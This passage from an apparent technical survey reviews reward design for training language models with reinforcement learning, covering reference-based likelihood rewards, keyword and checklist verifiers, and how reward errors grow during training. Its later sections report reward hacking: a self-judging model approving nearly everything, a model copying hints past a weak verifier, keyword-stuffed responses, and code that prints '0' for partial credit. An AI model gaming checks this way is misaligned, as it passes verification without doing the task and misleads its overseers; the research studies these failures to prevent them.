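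Emadi likewise explains the difference from Jia and colleagues by saying that coverage worsens exponentially with depth in long reasoning. That doesn't fit Emadi's own three-situation example, where the data reach each situation with a probability of at least 0.1 at every step, so no policy can reach one more than ten times as often as the data do. Blurring the past helps this kind of coverage.

A better explanation is that the theorems address different problems. Jia and colleagues bound the error in a policy's expected total reward, and they allow individual step rewards to be wrong if the errors cancel. Emadi's bound is about judging whether one particular early step was sound, and it applies to tests that use only final outcomes. A learner that also reads the responses can work backwards, but only if situations recur. It can learn which late situations tend to succeed, and then which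 earlier ones tend to lead to them, without having to detect the faint link between the first step and the last.

### When the situation is the whole text

In raw text, different responses hardly ever reach the same situation. The situation before each token is the entire prefix, so the last situation contains the whole response, and covering it means covering whole responses. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when discussing DPO, writing that coverage for token-level language models "essentially reduces to" coverage of whole sequences. The gap between 2 and a million in the coin-toss example therefore disappears because the smaller number rises to match the larger. If a new policy makes every token of some 1,000-token response 1% more likely than the old policy did, the response becomes about 21,000 times as likely. At 10% per token, the factor is about $10^{41}$.

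The bound of Jia and colleagues still holds in this setting, but it may guarantee very little. In the earlier example, openings A and B are now different prefixes, so "C after A" and "C after B" are different choices in different situations, and the three observed scores imply nothing about the fourth.

A better algorithm for outcome rewards may not help either. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) considers methods that can only sample responses from a reference model and look up the rewards of finished ones. In the worst case, the number of rewards they must look up grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient for whole sequences.

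That coefficient is not always huge, however. Suppose the old policy solves a problem 10% of the time, and the new one writes only those correct solutions, in the same proportions. Every correct solution becomes ten times as likely, and no prefix gains more than that, so $C = 10$ even for responses of 10,000 tokens. Outcome labels are thus well suited to making a policy do reliably what it already does sometimes. The theory gives much less support for using them to teach it solutions it almost never writes, as Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also found.

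Training that collects new responses as it goes depends less on the original data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that needs about $C_{\text{cov}} H^3/\varepsilon^2$ responses, where $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the coverage that the best possible dataset would provide. The algorithm fits the rewards and values together. Fitting a reward model first and then using its scores to guide exploration can fail completely, because a wrong model may keep the policy away from the responses that would correct it. The paper also describes a two-step problem with $d$ unknown reward parameters, where learning takes about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples with step rewards but exponentially many in $d$ with outcome rewards. Outcome labels may therefore be insufficient even when the horizon is short.

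The remaining option is to group prefixes by meaning, as Emadi does. If thousands of differently worded solutions have all established "five packs at $3 each", and only that fact matters for what follows, they are in the same situation. The argument about openings and endings then applies again, and $C$ can be far smaller than the ratio for whole texts.

Grouping requires the prefixes in a group to have the same prospects, but a policy that has just written a confused paragraph may be more likely to make a mistake than one that reached the same equation cleanly. Emadi shows that small mismatches add up over the remaining steps. If each step's probabilities are off by 0.001, the gap between the outcome probabilities under the two hypotheses can exceed the decay formula's limit by up to 0.1 over 50 steps. Finer groups reduce the mismatch but recur less often.

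A neural reward model presumably groups prefixes in this way when it gives similar scores to similar prefixes. The value of outcome labels for long text therefore seems to depend on how well the network's representation groups prefixes with the same expected outcome. None of these papers measures coverage for such groups in a language model, so the favourable bound has not yet been connected to any real training run.

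## Scoring long free-form answers against a reference

The theorems about outcome labels assume that every finished response comes with a correct label. Comparing the response with a reference answer can provide that label when the answer is a class, a number or a short string, but not when it is an explanation or a proof, because a good answer can differ from the reference in almost every word.

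Exact matching can reject correct answers even when the reference is short. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, asked a model whether quantum physics is deterministic. The reference answer was "No", and the model's 16 answers took 10 different forms, including "Quantum physics is not deterministic." Exact matching accepts only "No" and marks all the other forms wrong.

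Hand-written rules can match equivalent numbers, but they work much less well on sentences. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) had people mark responses to 50 mathematics questions and 50 general ones, then tested how well automatic scores separated right responses from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a rule-based checker scored 0.95 in mathematics and 0.61 on general questions, while a small language model trained as a verifier scored 0.92 and 0.69.

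Another option is to score a response by the probability the model assigns to the reference answer after its own reasoning. Some of the step-by-step methods described earlier use this probability to credit parts of a response, but here it replaces the outcome label.

### Turning a probability into a reward

Let $c$ be the reasoning and $a^*$ a reference answer of $n$ tokens. Let $p_t = \pi_\theta(a^*_t \mid x, c, a^*_{<t})$ be the probability of token $t$ of the reference, given the prompt $x$, the reasoning and the earlier tokens of the reference. The table shows four ways to combine these probabilities, with the result of each when every token has a probability of 0.9.

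| Reward | Formula | 5 tokens | 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full probability | $\prod_t p_t$ | 0.59 | 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> |
| Average token probability | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t p_t$ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Log-probability | $\sum_t \ln p_t$ | −0.53 | −31.6 |
| Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \ln p_t$ | −0.105 | −0.105 |

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use the full probability of the reference answer as the reward in a method called VeriFree. If only one string is correct, this reward equals the average score from exact matching. For example, if the reasoning gives the reference a probability of 0.3, a sampled answer scores 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree always gives 0.3. They prove that removing this randomness never increases the variance of the gradient estimate.

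The training set contained about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with reference answers of fewer than seven tokens. Training raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on MMLU-Pro from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% when a trained verifier supplied the rewards. With smaller models, the two methods performed about equally well. In a separate experiment on mathematics, adding other correct forms of each answer to the training data helped only slightly.

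Those results depend on short answers. For a 300-token answer, raising every token's probability from 0.90 to 0.91 multiplies the full probability by 28, but the result is still only 5 × 10<sup>−13</sup>, too small to produce a useful update. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation within a group, as GRPO does, would restore the scale, but in a group of eight, a response with 28 times the reward of each of the other seven would then receive nearly all the positive credit. The log-probability changes from −31.6 to −28.3, an ordinary difference that training can use.

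Yu and colleagues chose the average token probability for their method, RLPR, because a product is too sensitive to single tokens. They compare two three-token references whose last two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9. The first token has a probability of 0.01 in one and 0.05 in the other, so it is unlikely in both, perhaps because the model would have used a synonym. The products are 0.0063 and 0.0315, a fivefold difference, while the averages are nearly equal, at 0.537 and 0.550.

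The same insensitivity can hide a serious error. In a 300-token reference, no single token can change the average by more than 1/300, whether it is an interchangeable adjective or the word "not". Many tokens are also easy to predict without reasoning, so RLPR subtracts the average the reference receives with no reasoning and replaces negative results with zero.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, RLPR raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 40.9% to 53.6%. Training with a model-based verifier reached 52.0%, and VeriFree reached 49.4% when Yu and colleagues ran it on the same base model. Replacing the average in RLPR's reward with a product lowered accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems that require theorems, from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the untrained model's 41.4%.

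This is good evidence for averaging when answers are mostly short. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the experiments behind both methods used answers of around ten words.

### Short and long answers compared

In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) tested all four rewards on both kinds of answer. They also tested JEPO, which samples several pieces of reasoning for a prompt, averages the reference's probability across them, and takes the logarithm of that average.

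The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, each with 3 billion parameters. Two of the datasets, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000), have short answers that software can check. The other two, Alpaca (general instructions and responses) and NuminaProof (mathematical proofs), have long answers and no automatic check. Alpaca and NuminaProof each have about 50,000 training examples.

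The two main baselines were supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to write the reference straight after the prompt with no reasoning, and ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded exact matches. The table shows the percentage of short answers that were right when the model always chose its most likely next token, averaged over two runs.

| Training | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
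|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 21.2 | 10.1 | 14.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.4 | 18.3 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| Exact match | 42.7 | 55.9 | 28.6 | 38.3 |
| Full probability | 44.2 | 56.5 | 31.8 | 38.7 |
| Average token probability | 44.0 | 57.4 | 30.8 | 39.2 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 56.8 | 32.4 | 37.9 |
| Average log-probability | 43.7 | 56.1 | 32.2 | 38.1 |

All the reinforcement learning methods did about equally well. Zhou and colleagues had warned that log-probability methods could teach a model to ignore its own reasoning. These methods train the model at full strength to write the reference answer even when its reasoning reached a different one, for example to write "6" after concluding that there are 7 apples. VeriFree weights that part of the update by the probability of the reference, so it has little effect when the reasoning and the reference disagree. The log-probability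 models show no sign of this problem in the table.

Models trained with log-probability rewards did worse when they sampled each token at random from their predicted probabilities. Qwen's accuracy on MATH was then 44.2% with log-probability, 53.3% with full probability and 55.4% with exact match. This is probably because log-probability training spreads some probability over every plausible answer. Under full probability, raising the correct answer's probability from 0 to 0.01 hardly changes the reward, but the logarithm penalises a probability near zero very heavily.

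The same spreading gave the log-probability models much lower perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. A model that predicts every token with certainty scores 1. For Qwen's answers on MATH, perplexity was 1.55 with log-probability, 1.99 with supervised fine-tuning, 5.85 with full probability and 8.25 with exact match.

For long answers, the researchers could measure only how well the models predicted the references. The next table gives perplexity, with the average reasoning length in tokens in brackets. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning produce no reasoning, and the five tokens listed for them are formatting.

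| Training | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 (474) | 3.27 (226) | 3.85 (134) | 4.04 (84) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.04 (5) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (5) | 2.44 (5) |
| Full probability | 3.62 (470) | 3.27 (225) | 4.84 (59) | 3.66 (17) |
| Average token probability | 3.05 (9) | 2.78 (10) | 2.59 (9) | 2.46 (15) |
| Log-probability | 3.04 (9) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (14) | 2.44 (17) |
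| Average log-probability | 3.06 (9) | 2.78 (9) | 2.57 (14) | 2.44 (14) |
| JEPO | 3.04 (34) | 2.78 (14) | 2.57 (15) | 2.45 (17) |

Models trained with full probability as the reward learned nothing about proofs, as expected from the arithmetic. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that log-probability is the only reward that performs well in every setting. However, it is only slightly better than average token probability on long answers, and its advantage is mainly in the perplexity of short ones.

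On long answers, using log-probability as the reward only matched supervised fine-tuning, and it did so by almost eliminating the reasoning that reinforcement learning was supposed to improve. The test measured perplexity, which is closely related to this reward, so it also favoured log-probability. Nobody graded the proofs or replies that the trained models wrote, so the experiment does not show whether they were good.

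### Why the reasoning disappeared

With log-probability rewards, the reasoning became shorter early in training on every dataset. Its length later recovered on datasets with short answers but not on those with long ones. Kwiatkowski and colleagues traced the initial drop to a pattern already present in the models before training. They sampled 1,000 pieces of reasoning for each of 100 problems and found that the reference tended to have a lower log-probability after longer reasoning. The model predicted the reference better straight after the question than after its own reasoning. Since training compares responses to the same prompt, it favoured the shorter ones.

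Penalising departures from the original model or penalising short reasoning kept the reasoning from collapsing, but made the model worse at predicting the reference answer. Before reinforcement learning began, a model was also trained to write reference answers after its own reasoning. Its reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but its perplexity was still no better than with supervised fine-tuning.

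The researchers offer two explanations for why reasoning didn't help, but consider neither complete. First, credit assignment may be harder in long reasoning, so its benefits take longer to appear. This could explain a drop followed by a recovery, but not why full probability produced no drop on short answers. If it were correct, the penalty for short reasoning should also have helped. Second, a long answer may give the network enough tokens to reason internally as it writes, while a short answer requires it to reason beforehand. Datasets with answers of intermediate length could test the second explanation.

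Training time may also matter. Tang and colleagues, who introduced JEPO in 2025, eventually did better than supervised fine-tuning on long answers, but they trained for about ten times as long and with larger batches.

The reasoning may have disappeared partly because the logarithm penalises risk. Suppose a theorem has two standard proofs and the model can't tell which one the reference uses. Without reasoning, it might give the opening of each proof a probability of 0.5, which has a logarithm of −0.69. If it reasons first and commits to one proof, the probability of the reference's opening might be 0.99 half the time and 0.01 the other half. The average probability is still 0.5, but the average logarithm falls to −2.31. A log-probability reward is therefore higher when the model leaves the choice open, even though committing to either proof could produce a good answer. This can't be the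 whole cause, because the reasoning also disappeared when the reward was average token probability, which doesn't penalise this gamble.

### Crediting answers that differ from the reference

All of these rewards ignore the answer that the model actually wrote. Xiao and colleagues' conditional expectation reward does score it, by asking whether the reasoning that leads to this answer also tends to lead to the reference. For a generated answer $a$, the reward is

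$$\rho(a, a^*) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, a)}\big[\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, c)\big] \approx \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \pi_\theta(a \mid x, c_j)\,\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, c_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \pi_\theta(a \mid x, c_j)},$$

where $c_1, \dots, c_M$ are pieces of reasoning sampled for the same prompt. The estimate is an average of the reference's probability, and reasoning counts for more if it makes $a$ likely. The table works through an invented case with three samples, where the reference is "No".

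| Reasoning | Probability of "No" | Probability of "It is not deterministic" | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Sample 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Sample 3 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Reward for this answer | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.06 |

The paraphrase gets the same score as the reference because the same reasoning produces both, so no rule was needed to check that they mean the same thing.

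However, the reward measures association, and a wrong answer can also be closely associated with the right one. In one example from Xiao and colleagues, the correct count was 14. The answer 14 received a reward of 0.752, 13 received 0.313, and 94 received almost nothing. They attribute the score for 13 to its closeness to 14, but the formula contains no measure of numerical distance. A model that is uncertain whether to count one more item will associate the two numbers, and it could equally associate a correct claim with a common misconception.

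The method also does not remove the problem of length. Xiao and colleagues prove that the average reward over the model's answers equals the model's probability of matching the reference exactly, so for a 300-token reference the average is as tiny as VeriFree's. The weights also become less useful when the generated answer is long, because its exact wording is usually far more likely after its own reasoning than after the reasoning in any other sample. The estimate then reduces to the probability that this one piece of reasoning gives the reference, which is VeriFree's reward.

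The researchers trained Qwen3 models on 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics and tested them on six benchmarks with short or multiple-choice answers.

| Reward | Average, 4B model | Average, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.8% | 38.9% |
| VeriFree | 44.9% | 48.4% |
| Exact match | 46.5% | 49.5% |
| Rules | 47.6% | 51.7% |
| Trained verifier | 47.7% | 51.8% |
| Conditional expectation | 48.7% | 52.3% |
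| Conditional expectation and rules | 49.0% | 52.5% |

The new reward did best among the single methods, by a point or less. Rules did about as well when the training questions were mathematical. Training the smaller model took 45 hours with exact match and 67 hours with the new reward using 16 samples per estimate. With four samples per estimate, training took 56 hours and the model scored 48.0%.

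### Comparing the reasoning with a reference solution

In *P2S*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026) create guidance for individual steps by showing the policy the question and the reference answer and having it write several solutions. The solution whose reasoning gives the reference answer the highest probability becomes the reference solution, $g$.

They then divide each new response into steps. The reward for an intermediate step $i$ is

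$$r_i = \max_t \big[\log \pi_\theta(g_{\ge t} \mid x, c_{\le i}) - \log \pi_\theta(g_{\ge t} \mid x, \tilde c_{\le i})\big],$$

where $c_{\le i}$ is the reasoning so far, $\tilde c_{\le i}$ is a masked version of it, and $g_{\ge t}$ is the reference solution from position $t$ onwards. A step scores well if the reasoning up to that point makes some remaining part of the reference solution easier to predict. The last step instead receives the log-probability of the reference answer. Training combines the step scores into one reward for the response, giving later steps more weight.

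This reward applies only when all sampled responses to a question fail and outcome rewards give no signal. In one example, two responses reached a wrong answer. The first began with the wrong dates, and its steps scored 0.12 and 0.09. The second identified the right people or things at the start, and that step scored 0.87.

The experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and on medical exam questions. Three language models judged the answers. On DROP, average accuracy was 70.7% for P2S, 67.6% for RLPR and 63.3% for VeriFree. On the medical questions, P2S scored 24.3% and RLPR 22.9%.

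The quality of the reference solution mattered. Adding the step reward with a randomly chosen reference solution lowered accuracy on DROP from 68.4% to 66.2%. P2S also penalises valid reasoning that differs from the reference solution, so the problem of having many valid answers becomes one of having many valid lines of reasoning. The reference answers in both datasets had at most 50 characters, so the results do not show that P2S works for long ones.

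### Checking for parts of a reference

Jiang and colleagues' method, RLVRR, is designed for long responses. Instead of scoring the whole reference, it checks for selected parts of it. A language model first lists the key points that an answer should cover, then picks out a few keywords from the reference for each point. The keywords make up about 15% of the text. During training, simple software finds them in each response and computes

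$$r_{\text{content}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence of } K_m^{\text{ref}} \text{ and } K_m}{\max\big(|K_m^{\text{ref}}|, |K_m|\big)},$$

where $M$ is the number of key points, $K_m^{\text{ref}}$ is the list of keywords for point $m$ in the order they appear in the reference, and $K_m$ is the corresponding list from the response. The longest common subsequence is the longest run of keywords that occurs in both lists in the same order, with gaps allowed.

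Suppose the reference mentions "inflation", "interest rates" and "borrowing". A response that swaps the first two scores 2/3. A response that repeats the whole list twice scores 1/2, because the extra keywords increase the denominator but not the match. A second reward checks style, using short programs that a language model writes to test properties such as length and formatting. The final reward is the average of the two.

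The researchers used 10,000 prompts, with references written by GPT-4o-mini. The table averages results over five benchmarks for open-ended instructions. The average mixes percentages with one score out of ten, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Training | Prompts | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| BLEU overlap with the reference | 10,000 | 23.8 | 31.6 |
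| Supervised fine-tuning | 10,000 | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| RLPR | 10,000 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Preference-trained reward model | 10,000 | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 100,000 | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| RLVRR | 10,000 | 31.1 | 39.8 |

RLPR was only slightly better than supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. This agrees with what Kwiatkowski and colleagues found for average token probability on long answers, and here the benchmarks assessed text that the models had written. RLVRR did better than supervised fine-tuning that used ten times as many prompts. Compared with random rewards, RLVRR added 0.7% to the time per training step, and the preference-trained reward model added 8.3%.

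When the researchers ignored keyword order and rewarded the share of keywords present, the smaller model's average fell from 31.1 to 17.8, because it learned to write very long responses that contained as many keywords as possible. Removing the content reward lowered the average almost as much, to 18.1, while removing the style reward lowered it only to 28.3.

The main weakness of this reward is that it does not check meaning. "Inflation raised interest rates and reduced borrowing" contains the same keywords in the same order as a sentence that states the opposite. A response can also lose credit for making a good point that the reference omits. Jiang and colleagues reduce this problem by using three references and taking the best match for each key point, but one reference did nearly as well, at 30.7.

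### Checklists when no reference exists

For some prompts, even one reference is hard to justify. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) derives the label from the prompt instead. A language model turns the prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no requirements, a verifier checks the response against each one, and the reward is the share that the response meets. If the prompt asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", a response that meets two of these requirements earns 2/3. This graded reward can favour incomplete responses.

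Separate judgements can be more reliable than one overall verdict. If the verifier's errors on $K$ items are independent, the variance of their average is at most $1/(4K)$. In a direct test of accuracy on instructions that a program could check, GPT-OSS-20B accepted only 48% of the responses that met every requirement when it gave an overall verdict. When it judged one requirement at a time, it accepted 87% of the requirements that a response had met. The share of failures it correctly rejected rose less, from 66% to 72%.

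The main experiments trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions with mechanically checkable requirements. Its score rose from 73.9% to 84.2% with GPT-OSS-20B as the verifier and to 85.0% with a 120-billion-parameter verifier. Verifying with exact rules for the same kinds of instruction gave 88.9%. In shorter runs with the larger verifier, replacing the generated checklists with the true requirements closed part of that gap, raising the score from 84.0% to 86.6%.

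Dash and colleagues also tried having the policy judge its own responses, which removes the need for a separate verifier. When training updated the generator and the judge together without safeguards, the IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. The model could raise its reward by approving more responses instead of writing better ones, and it ended up answering "yes" to almost everything.

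The full method, Soft-SVeRL, adds several safeguards. The model keeps training as a verifier on examples with known labels, and on recent responses where its repeated judgements mostly agreed. Generator rewards depend on several judgements of each item, and a penalty discourages "yes" votes on responses that failed at least one requirement. With eight judgements per item, the score rose about three points to 77.0% after 100 steps. The external verifiers produced gains of more than ten points, but those runs lasted 500 steps. The method still needs some labelled examples to keep its judgements accurate.

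A checklist label measures whether an answer meets the listed requirements, so anything missing from the list goes unrewarded. This matters little on IFEval, where the requirements cover things like length, format and keywords. But an essay can meet a similar list and still be wrong or badly argued, and these experiments did not test whether a checklist could catch those faults.

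## Partial credit and reward errors during training

A checklist, a keyword score or a learned reward model can grade nearly every response in a test set correctly and still train a policy badly, because training changes the responses it has to grade while the test set stays fixed.

An image classifier does not face this problem. If it mislabels one photograph in a thousand, its error rate will stay about the same as long as the photographs come from the same source, because its answers don't affect which photographs people take. A reward model's scores do affect what the policy writes next. The three-class example of cat, dog and horse is safe for a different reason. The reward of every class is known, so no class can gain probability from a wrong score.

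Training can make a rare reward error common. Suppose half of a policy's responses are wrong and score 0, 49.9% are right and score 1, and the other 0.1% are wrong but contain a phrase that earns them a score of 2. On a test set drawn from this policy, the reward model misjudges one response in a thousand. The ideal RLHF policy, as before, weights each response by its original probability times $\exp(R/b)$, where $b$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the original policy. The overrated responses make up 0.4% of the ideal policy's output at $b = 1$ and 98% at $b = 0.1$.

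Cobbe and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem in best-of-N selection, where accuracy fell beyond 400 samples. One response is to update the reward model during training, as PRIME does. For the same reason, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the benchmark's responses differ from those of the policy being trained.

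### Errors that a verifier accepts

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study this process for a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The policy is then correct with probability $p(1-q)$, while its expected reward is just $p$. Reward rises and correctness falls whenever

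$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p,$$

where a dot marks the rate of change during training. For example, if $p$ rises from 0.60 to 0.80 while $q$ rises from 0.50 to 0.70, correctness drops from 0.30 to 0.24.

Whether $q$ grows depends on two factors. The first is how common accepted errors are. They contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share, so training reinforces them more when they are more common. The second is what the policy's features have in common. If the change that makes correct responses more likely than rejected ones also favours accepted errors, $q$ grows faster, but if it disfavours them, $q$ can shrink. In simulations with a simple policy, correctness improved when 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, improved and then declined at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%.

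Wrongly accepted responses cannot be identified from the training record alone. Two tasks can have the same prompts, responses and verdicts even if every accepted response is right in one task and some are wrong in the other. No program that relies only on the record can tell these tasks apart. By the same argument, no penalty computed only from the policy and the verifier can be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors while sparing correct responses. The theorem does not rule out detection by a reader who knows the subject, because that knowledge is additional information about correctness.

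Moya and colleagues then trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the correct last two digits and wrong digits before them, so the model could pass by copying the hint. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% incorrect responses that the verifier accepted, and 40% responses that it rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

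Their remedy audits accepted responses to check whether they are really correct. It adds a term to the training update that lowers the probability of the errors found. The researchers remove the part of this term that would change how fast acceptance is rising. Since accepted responses are either right or wrong, any probability the term takes from errors goes to correct responses. The model reached 97.2% correctness when every accepted response was audited and 95.2% when a quarter were.

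The task suited this remedy because the prompts had one obvious shortcut, the audits contained no errors, and the model had already learned to write correct responses. For long essays or proofs, even a quarter of the accepted responses could be too many for people to check.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A reward model that makes no ranking errors can still be a poor teacher if its scores barely differ. Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the score over the responses that the policy writes to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

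$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score.

Ranking accuracy does not measure the gaps between scores. Suppose a reward model gives gibberish 0, a passable answer 0.98 and an excellent one 0.99. The ranking is correct, but a policy that already writes fluently produces only passable and excellent answers, and a difference of 0.01 gives it little to learn from. Rescaling the scores over a whole dataset would not help much if the gap between gibberish and passable answers took up most of the range. A weaker policy that still writes gibberish might learn quickly from the same reward model, so the best reward model depends on the policy being trained.

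A further theorem gives an extreme case of this. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily more slowly than another reward model whose accuracy is at most $2/N$, where $N$ is the number of possible responses. A reward model would have an accuracy of $2/N$, or 0.2% with 1,000 responses, if it ranked the best response above all the others but reversed every other pair. Training could still move the policy directly toward that response.

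This theorem assumes exact gradients and a separate adjustable parameter for each response, which no language model has. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the general point. In some of them, a reward model with higher variance produced better results than training directly on the true reward.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue that whether a wrong score does damage depends on the policy's starting probabilities as well as on the scores.

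| Error | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
| A wrong score below the policy's starting average | Harmless, because the response attracts no probability |
| A wrong score for a response the policy almost never writes | Harmless |
| A low score for a mediocre response | Can speed up learning |
| A middling score for a bad response that is likelier than the best one | Can slow learning |
| A bad response scored above the best one | Can cause reward hacking |

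The first row has an exception, since a low score for the best response prevents the policy from learning it. The second row is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which 0.1% of responses took over, because the theorem covers training of a fixed length, while the calculation gave the end point of unlimited training. The longer the training, the rarer a response has to be for its score not to matter.

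The helpful error is the surprising one. It follows from how policy gradients move probability. In the simplest version of the theory, responses share no features, and the raw score $\ell(y)$ that the policy converts into a probability for response $y$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\ell(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward and $V$ is the policy's current average reward. A response gains in proportion to its advantage and also to its probability, so a common response that is fairly good can outpace a rare one that is excellent.

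The table applies this rule to three responses, using made-up starting probabilities and the rewards from Shang and colleagues' simulations. The last two columns show how fast each probability changes at the start of training.

| Response | Starting probability | True reward | Change with true rewards | Change if mediocre scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | −0.002 | +0.007 |
| Mediocre | 0.60 | 0.8 | +0.175 | −0.010 |
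| Bad | 0.35 | −1 | −0.173 | +0.003 |

With the true rewards, the average reward is 0.18. The best response exceeds it by 0.82 and the mediocre one by 0.62, but the mediocre one is 12 times as likely, so its raw score rises about nine times as fast. The best response's probability then falls to about 1% while the mediocre one's climbs to nearly 99%. The policy eventually recovers, but the best response takes more than 500 units of training time to reach 90%. It takes only about 12 units if the reward wrongly treats the mediocre response as bad.

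Training on samples adds to the difficulty. A group of eight sampled responses includes the best response 34% of the time at the start, but only 8% of the time after its probability has fallen to 1%.

Similarity between responses can change this result. Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre response need not hinder learning the best one if their features overlap, because learning the mediocre response then also makes the best one more likely. If the features oppose each other, the policy may never reach the best response. A half-finished proof that uses the right method presumably overlaps with the best response, while a confident guess may be closer to opposing it.

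These categories suggest a different way to grade reward models. Ordinary ranking accuracy counts an error whenever a rejected response outscores the preferred one. The harm-aware version doesn't count the error if the rejected response still scores below the policy's average. Suppose the preferred response scores 0.3, the rejected one scores 0.4, and the policy's average score is 0.6. Training will push the policy away from both responses, so the wrong order does little damage.

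To test this measure, the researchers trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, using a separate reward model as a proxy for the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the language models' improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on a public benchmark, RewardBench 2, was a much weaker predictor than accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set, so benchmark rank alone is weak evidence for choosing a reward model.

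### Half credit for one constraint out of two

Partial credit means deliberately giving a middling score to a response that fails the task, so the same theory applies. Shang and colleagues tested it on prompts with two added constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each satisfied constraint, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on several datasets, each with its own pair of constraints.

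When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, it sometimes learned only the easier one with half credit, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When it initially satisfied the two at similar rates, both rewards tended to work well.

A simplified calculation helps to explain this. Let the policy satisfy constraints A and B independently, with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, and give each its own raw score. The gradients on B's raw score are

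$$\tfrac12\,p_B(1-p_B)\ \text{ with half credit}, \qquad p_A\,p_B(1-p_B)\ \text{ with all-or-nothing reward}.$$

The all-or-nothing gradient on B is $2p_A$ times the half-credit gradient. If the policy satisfies A 90% of the time and B 5% of the time, the all-or-nothing reward pushes 1.8 times as hard on B as half credit does and only a tenth as hard on A, so most of the training goes toward B, the constraint the policy has yet to learn. If the policy satisfies each constraint only 5% of the time, the all-or-nothing reward pushes a tenth as hard on both, and half credit has the advantage.

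In this calculation, half credit slows learning of the harder constraint but never blocks it. A real model shares parameters between the constraints, so learning one can interfere with the other. In the experiments, the starting rates alone did not determine whether the model learned both constraints. With half credit, it quickly learned both constraints in some pairs with very different rates, even though the all-or-nothing reward failed on those pairs.

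### Programs that run but do nothing

Partial credit does the most damage when a response can earn it without attempting the task. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) is a system for training models to write code in less common programming languages, and it tests each program only by its output. In one experiment, the policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, received the full reward of 1 for a Lua program that passed every test and 0.2 for one that ran without an error but produced wrong output.

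| Reward | Codeforces test problems | LiveCodeBench problems |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 24.76% | 23.00% |
| With 0.2 for running, run 1 | 13.33% | 18.57% |
| With 0.2 for running, run 2 | 15.62% | 20.16% |

During training, reward from partial credit rose faster than reward from full credit. The models often introduced a "draft" answer and then generated a program that ignored the problem, for instance by printing "0".

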